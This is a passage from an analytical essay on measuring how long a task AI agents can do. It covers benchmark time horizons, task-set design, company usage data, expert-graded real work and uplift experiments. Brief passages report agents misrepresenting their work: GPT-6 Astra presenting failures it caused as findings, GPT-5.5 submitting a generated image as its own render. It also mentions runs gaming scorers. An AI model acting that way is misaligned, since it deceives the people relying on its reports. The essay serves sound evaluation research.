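An index also depends on the tests it includes. Epoch AI found that progress recently sped up on the index and two other measures, but cautions that all three focus on programming and mathematics. Results in those fields are easy to check automatically, and companies have concentrated their training there. An average over such tests is weak evidence about week-long work whose results are hard to check.

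Converting an index into a time horizon takes three steps, which Nguyen and Fithian call capability anchoring:

1. Estimate the abilities of agents and the difficulties of tasks from the results.
2. For tasks with known human times, fit a curve that relates time to difficulty.
3. Find the human time at which the difficulty matches the agent's ability.

*BRIDGE* (2026) applies this idea to several benchmarks and finds that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It then infers human times for new benchmarks from AI results alone, and estimates a doubling time of about six months. However, Nguyen and Fithian found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's data, so the linear relationship is an approximation even at lengths with plenty of tasks.

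Nobody can check the line relating difficulty to task length beyond the longest tasks in the set. Suppose those tasks take 30 hours and an agent's ability is 0.6 units above their difficulty, so it passes 65% of them. The agent's horizon then depends entirely on how fast difficulty rises beyond 30 hours.

| Rise in difficulty beyond 30 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.3 units per unit of log time | 222 hours |
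| 0.6 units, as below 30 hours | 82 hours |
| 1.2 units | 49 hours |

The agent's results are identical in all three rows. Adding other benchmarks would make the estimate of its ability more precise, but determining which row is right requires tasks longer than 30 hours with known human times. For this reason, Nguyen and Fithian warn against assuming the straight line continues.

Linking also assumes that one ability score is enough, so an agent that improves at competition mathematics must improve at managing a long software project by a predictable amount. The relationship between human time and AI success is stronger in some fields than in others. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by METR that found a low correlation for understanding video, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

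Inferring human times from AI results is even riskier. Agents are much weaker at operating a computer by looking at its screen than at software tasks, so a screen-based job that takes a person one minute can be as hard for them as a software task that takes a person 40 to 100 minutes. A conversion fitted to software tasks would therefore estimate 40 to 100 minutes for the one-minute job. Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing ability scores directly when the link to human time is doubtful.

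### Choosing tasks near an agent's limit

In adaptive testing, the evaluator selects each new task based on the results so far, choosing a harder one after a pass and an easier one after a failure. A run gives the most information about ability when its result is least predictable, because the information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success.

Matching task length to an agent's time horizon saves only a modest share of agent runs. With a 40-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, a run on a 16-hour task gives 93% as much information about the horizon as a run on a 40-hour task. A run on a 4-hour task gives 64% as much, and a run on a 160-hour task gives 85%. If the evaluator spread runs evenly over tasks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 40, 80 and 160 hours, the average run would give 75% as much information as one at 40 hours. Using only 40-hour tasks would therefore save a quarter of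 the runs.

If a run's price is proportional to the task's length, a 4-hour task gives more than six times as much information per dollar as a 40-hour task. A program that chose tasks by information per dollar would therefore run mostly short ones. Its estimate would look precise because the program assumed the slope of the curve, but the evaluator would learn little about whether the agent can do a week's work.

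Choosing tasks by difficulty works better than choosing them by length, since tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. Earlier agents' results can help find tasks whose outcome is uncertain for a similar agent. They help little with the hardest tasks, which every earlier agent has failed, because the evaluator can't tell which are slightly too hard and which are impossible.

METR used a simple version of this approach when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest tasks. METR could not find an upper bound, which shows that targeting cannot make up for a lack of sufficiently hard tasks.

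Selecting tasks because an earlier agent failed them can also make a new agent look better when it isn't. For example, an agent might always pass a third of tasks, always fail another third and pass the rest half the time. If an evaluator runs it once and keeps only the tasks it failed, the same agent will pass about 17% of them on a second attempt. A new agent that passes 17% may therefore be no better. If the evaluator runs the first agent six times and keeps only the tasks it failed every time, it will pass less than 1% of them on another attempt. This is one good reason to repeat runs when building a difficult subset.

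When adaptive selection gives agents different tasks, comparisons between them are less precise than paired comparisons on the same tasks. Giving every agent the same core tasks, and choosing only the additional tasks adaptively, keeps most of the precision of pairing.

### A specification for a week-long task set

Lee points out that a test needs tasks on both sides of an agent's limit, so a set for measuring horizons of around 40 hours needs many tasks that take people well over 40 hours. With a slope of 0.6, an agent's success rate falls to 30% at about four times its horizon, so the longest tasks should take about 160 hours.

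| Human time | Tasks | Randomly chosen for timing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 20 | 5 |
| 16 hours | 20 | 5 |
| 40 hours | 40 | 10 |
| 80 hours | 20 | 5 |
| 160 hours | 20 | 5 |

The 120 tasks should come from at least 80 families, with no more than two tasks in each. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the set provides about as much statistical information as 90 independent tasks. Some of the longest tasks could involve rebuilding existing software, but such tasks should make up no more than about a fifth of any length band, so that the longest tasks don't measure only that skill.

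Evaluators should also set a quota for messy tasks within each band. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that choosing tasks by duration alone tends to leave out those with unclear goals, which makes horizon estimates too long. If an agent passes 60% of clear two-day tasks and 30% of unclear ones, and real work is an even mix, its true success rate is 45%. A set with nine clear tasks for every unclear one would show 57% and more than double the estimated horizon.

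Two runs per task are enough for most of the set, given how expensive tasks and runs are. A random fifth of the tasks should get six runs to measure consistency. That makes 336 runs per agent, or $168,000 at $500 a run.

With two runs per task and a within-task correlation of two thirds, the horizon estimate for an agent with a true horizon of 40 hours would have a 95% margin of error of about a factor of 1.9 (21 to 77 hours). The factor rises to 2.3 at 80 hours and 3.3 at 160 hours. If two agents' results on the shared tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the set would have about an 80% chance of detecting a roughly 2.5-fold difference between their horizons. These figures don't account for errors in the human times.

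At least two experts who haven't seen any agent's results should estimate how long each task takes a person. Getting one successful timed attempt at each of the 30 randomly chosen tasks would take an expected 2,900 hours at a 60% success rate, or about $290,000 at $100 an hour. The success rate will probably be lower on the longest tasks, so the budget should allow for unfinished attempts. Five timed tasks are too few to correct the estimates in a single length band, because the margin of error would be a factor of about 3. The evaluator should instead fit one correction to all 30 tasks and let it vary smoothly with task length.

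Task lengths also have to suit the agents that will exist when the set is ready. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow almost sevenfold in the ten months it might take to build the set. A team that started in February 2026, when the leading horizon was about 12 hours, should have centred its task lengths near 80 hours and doubled every length in the table.

The evaluator should publish the analysis plan before running the first agent. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable choices of curve and tasks gave horizons from 5.8 to 12 hours, which leaves too much freedom to someone who has already seen the results. METR's note on those choices listed Bayesian models and separate difficulties for each task as approaches that Barry had not yet explored thoroughly. A plan can name such alternatives in advance as secondary analyses. It should include the following rules:

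1. Fit one slope to all agents for the main result, and publish a flexible curve beside it.
2. Estimate uncertainty by redrawing whole families, using the same draw for every agent so that comparisons have their own intervals.
3. In each round, also redraw the human times from their estimated errors, including the error in the correction from timed tasks.
4. Treat a person's unfinished attempt as evidence that the task takes longer, unless the person stopped for an unrelated reason.
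5. Decide whether a task is broken or a run gamed the scorer without knowing which agent made the run.
6. Count only finished tasks towards the horizon, and publish milestone scores separately.
7. Give only a lower bound for any agent that passes more than 70% of runs on the 160-hour tasks.

About a third of the tasks should carry over unchanged to the next version, so that the evaluator can tell whether a shift in the horizons comes from the new tasks or from the agents. The evaluator should also run each leading agent on the new tasks while that agent is still available. When METR introduced TH1.1, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

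## Evidence from real work and from experiments with people

Even a good set of long tasks leaves out much of the work that depends on colleagues, background knowledge and changing goals. AI companies give agents such work every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that of the research tasks given to the company's agents in October that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help, up from 23% in March.

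### Research tasks inside AI companies

Records of real work cost an evaluator little because the company pays for the runs anyway. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. The records also saturate more slowly than a fixed test because staff keep finding new tasks to give the AI.

If the success curve has a slope of 0.6, a 46% success rate at about three hours implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The rise from 23% to 46% would then mean the horizon grew almost sixfold in seven months, doubling every 2.8 months. With a slope of 0.9, it would have doubled every 4.2 months. METR's estimate of 3.6 months lies between the two. OpenAI's numbers therefore fit METR's growth rate, but the horizon is far shorter than the 12 hours METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

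These calculations assume that staff handed over the same mix of work in March and October. Success rates in OpenAI's data ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. If a tenth of all tasks had shifted from model-serving code to monitoring, the average would have risen by 5.4 points even if the agents had not improved. Explaining the whole 23-point gain this way would require a shift of 43% of all tasks, so a change in the mix is unlikely to be the full explanation.

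Changes in which tasks staff give an agent can also hide its progress. Suppose an agent passes 40% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones, and staff give it nine routine tasks for every hard one. Its overall success rate is 37%. Later the agent passes 60% of routine tasks and 30% of hard ones, and staff have become confident enough to give it equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is now 45%. The agent has improved by 20 percentage points on both kinds of task, but the success rate in the company's records has risen by only 8.

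People change what they work on when agents improve. Some developers in METR's productivity research told METR (2026) that they switched to tasks that suited the AI once they had agents. In a separate analysis, METR distinguishes the speed-up on tasks people did before, the speed-up on tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. For example, a researcher might spend an hour with an agent on a chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. That is a tenfold speed-up, but if the chart was worth only two hours of the researcher's time, the gain in value is twofold. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers, the median reported gain in value from AI tools was between 1.4 and 2 times, and METR warned that there were reasons to doubt even that.

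The human times are also a weak point, because when an agent does a task, nobody does it by hand as well, and the time a person would need has to be estimated. If the errors are as large as those Barry found in METR's estimates, a task estimated at three hours could easily take a person anywhere from 45 minutes to 11 hours. A company could check its estimates by randomly assigning a small share of its tasks to people instead of agents and recording how long they take.

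*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its model of that name, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It adds that some components are being automated while people remain involved. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures. If tasks of a few hours make up 30% of a project and agents complete 46% of them instantly, the project takes 14% less time, a speedup of only 1.16 times.

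Outsiders rarely see enough evidence to settle such questions. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and including other companies' models lowered it to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

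### Naam's case against METR's chart

The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the company data to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. Naam calculates that, for matching models at 80% reliability, the horizon extrapolated from METR's results is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

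Naam's 26.7 hours comes from converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, not from a METR measurement. The conversion requires extending a straight line well beyond the tasks that METR had timed people doing. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 in February was about 1 hour 10 minutes. Doubling every 3.6 months would have raised it to about 4.5 hours by September, a sixth of Naam's figure. But even the February measurement is six times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the conversion explains only part of the gap between Naam's figure and OpenAI's.

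The choice of 80% has little effect on the ratio, because when two curves have the same slope, the ratio between their horizons is the same at every level of reliability. A 12-minute horizon at 80% and a success rate of 46% at about three hours fit a curve with a slope of 0.58, almost the same as METR's slope for Opus 4.6.

A better reply to Naam is that the two horizons are measured in different people's hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes OpenAI's tasks as taking researchers two to four hours, and those researchers presumably know the company's code. METR times outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on issues from METR's own code. If the same ratio held at OpenAI, a job that takes one of its researchers 12 minutes would take a contractor 1 to 3.6 hours. That overlaps with what METR's measurements suggest, and it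 would shrink the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. The ratio comes from only a handful of issues, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

The two kinds of task also have different standards of success. METR removes tasks that turn out to be impossible or unfair, while a researcher may ask an agent for something that can't work, or forget to give it access to a file. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison. Impossible tasks have a large effect at 80% reliability, because an agent that can't pass 10% of its tasks must pass 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. The table assumes a slope of 0.6 on the tasks that are possible.

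| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of | 50% horizon is shorter by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 15% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 20% | no 80% horizon exists | 2.3 |

Together, unfamiliarity with the project and a modest share of impossible tasks could account for the whole 33-fold gap. Neither makes Naam's short horizons wrong for a company's purposes, because a manager choosing between an agent and an experienced colleague for a job needs to know how many hours the colleague would take, and some real requests will always be flawed.

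Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. A change in the tasks researchers hand over could explain the slow growth. If the share of impossible tasks rose from 10% to 13%, the 80% horizon would fall by 45% and the 50% horizon by only 12%, even if the agent were no worse. A constant difference between contractors and staff can't explain it, because that would shorten the horizon by the same factor at both dates. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks has doubled since March, which is hard to reconcile with slow progress, so the trend in these data depends heavily on the reliability level and the months compared.

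Company records could settle more of this dispute if they included people's success rate on a random sample of the same requests. An agent that completes 46% of tasks looks weak if researchers would complete 95% of them, but much less weak if they would complete 70%.

### Experts grading real tasks

Epoch AI took tasks from its own staff's work and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October round, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used a rubric listing what a good piece of work has to get right, and a score of 100% meant Epoch AI could safely automate the task. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

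Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An automatic scorer that checked only whether the experiment ran and produced a report might have passed this work.

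In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports Epoch AI's November tests of six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

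Eleven tasks support only broad conclusions. If an agent meets the standard on none of 11 independent tasks, its true success rate on such work could still be as high as 24%. It is also hard to establish a gap between two models. If the difference in their scores typically varies by 25 points from one task to another, the 95% margin on the average difference over 11 tasks is ±17 points, so the test could barely detect a 17-point lead.

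The choice of tasks also lowers the result. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful for finding what agents can't do yet, but it also keeps the number of tasks that meet the standard near zero, however much of Epoch AI's work agents take over. To track automation, Epoch AI would have to keep solved tasks in the count and weight each kind of task by the hours its staff spend on it.

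The Remote Labor Index covers more projects, all of them freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether a client would accept the agent's work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and GPT-5.5 (6.3%). The index launched with 240 projects, which gives a margin of error of about ±5 percentage points on Fable 5's result, so the rise is much too large to be chance. Agents are improving quickly at this work, though most attempts still fail.

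Human grading is expensive, so the index's makers tried replacing it with an AI judge. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes how the judge opened each piece of work in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept it. The team set the judge's threshold to match the 3.3% acceptance rate that human graders had given four earlier models. The judge then accepted far too much work from two newer models. One hazard is work that merely looks good. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a building that it had made with an image generator instead of rendering its own 3D model. A judge calibrated on weak agents may therefore fail on stronger ones.

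### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability. The users had not chosen to switch, so *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) could treat the ban as a natural experiment. Hua compared changes in the results of 297 Fable 5 users on the code-sharing site GitHub with changes in the results of 8,908 developers who never used the model.

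Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were merged within a week. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied 1,208 developers who moved to a newer model at one of five upgrades during 2026. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

Hua concludes that higher test scores did not translate into more finished work, but merge rates had little room to rise. The Fable 5 users had merged 92.7% of their pull requests before the model came out, which left about seven points to gain. An effect of 4.3 points would have removed more than half of the failures. Merging was also a weak check on quality. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by their own authors and 90% had no approval from anyone else.

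The number of merged pull requests had more room to rise. After an upgrade, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). This is decent evidence against a large immediate jump in the count, but little evidence about the amount of work, because a pull request counts once whether it replaces ten minutes or two days of human work. If a model let people take on larger changes, both of Hua's measures could stay the same.

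The developers also had limited exposure to Fable 5, which had been out for only three days before the ban. After it returned, only 27% of their pull requests named it. Developers who needed weeks to learn what the model could do, or who used it only for the hardest jobs, would have had little effect on the averages.

### METR's experiment with one fixed task

When an experiment gives everyone the same task and assigns the AI model at random, people's choices of model and task can't bias the comparison. METR did this in an eight-hour pilot with a fine-tuning script, published on 30 November, and found that people were about 1.8 times as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with Claude Opus 4.6.

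Such an experiment measures a speed-up more precisely when more people take part. The table shows the 95% interval around a measured speed-up of 1.8 for various group sizes, if people's times vary as much as those of successful attempts at METR's tasks (a log standard deviation of 0.78). It also shows the total pay for both groups at $100 an hour.

| People in each group | 95% interval | Pay |
|---|---|---|
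| 5 | 0.7 to 4.7 | $8,000 |
| 10 | 0.9 to 3.6 | $16,000 |
| 20 | 1.1 to 2.9 | $32,000 |
| 40 | 1.3 to 2.5 | $64,000 |

An experiment needs about 28 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true speed-up of 1.8. An experimenter could use fewer by recruiting people of similar skill, or by measuring everyone's speed on a practice task and adjusting for it.

Adding participants to a study of one task doesn't show how the speed-up varies between tasks. Suppose the logarithm of the speed-up has a standard deviation of 0.5 across all research tasks. Even a perfect measurement of 1.8 on one randomly chosen task would then be compatible with a typical speed-up anywhere between 0.7 and 4.8. METR's task, making a script faster, was also not very typical of research. It gives a clear score after every attempt, which suits current agents, whereas much research consists of deciding what to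 try and whether to believe the result.

The proposal *we need to get serious about uplift studies* would use about 50 tasks, each taking a person with AI an hour on average. It estimates a cost of roughly $10,000 for each new model, and perhaps ten times that with experts in a field such as AI research. With 50 perfectly measured tasks, the range from 0.7 to 4.8 would narrow to between 1.6 and 2.1. Real measurements would be noisier, because one or two people per task are too few to average out differences in skill. Even so, an experimenter with a fixed budget learns more about AI's general effect by testing many tasks than by testing many people on one task.

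Repeating METR's first experiment might give a very different result. In that experiment, which used data from February to June 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower, according to Becker and colleagues. The reanalysis *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates that if effects varied as much as they do in medical and economic trials, the results of repeated trials could plausibly range from a 55% reduction in the time taken to a 193% increase. One trial's confidence interval can be much narrower than this range because it covers only the chance variation within that trial.

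A speed-up can also make a small difference in results look large. Suppose people with the older model cut the script's runtime by 50% after four hours and 52% after eight. Someone with a better model who reached 52% after four hours would count as twice as fast, even though their result at four hours was only two percentage points better. On a task where progress continues steadily, the same twofold speed-up would reflect a much larger difference in results. Experimenters should therefore report the difference in final results as well as the time saved.

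A speed-up of 1.8 also can't be converted into a time horizon, because the horizon describes an agent working alone, while METR's participants could correct the model's mistakes and choose its next step. A model that never finishes a job by itself may still halve the time a person needs. The experiment is more useful for checking whether horizons matter in practice. If one model had a horizon several times longer than another's but people worked equally fast with both, an employer would have little reason to care about the difference.

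Extending the design to week-long tasks would make it expensive. With 28 people in each group working 40 hours at $100 an hour, one comparison on one task would cost $224,000 in pay, about 11 times the cost of timing people on a task of that length. Consecutive models may also differ by less than Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 do. Detecting a 1.3-fold speed-up would take about 140 people per group and cost more than $1.1 million.
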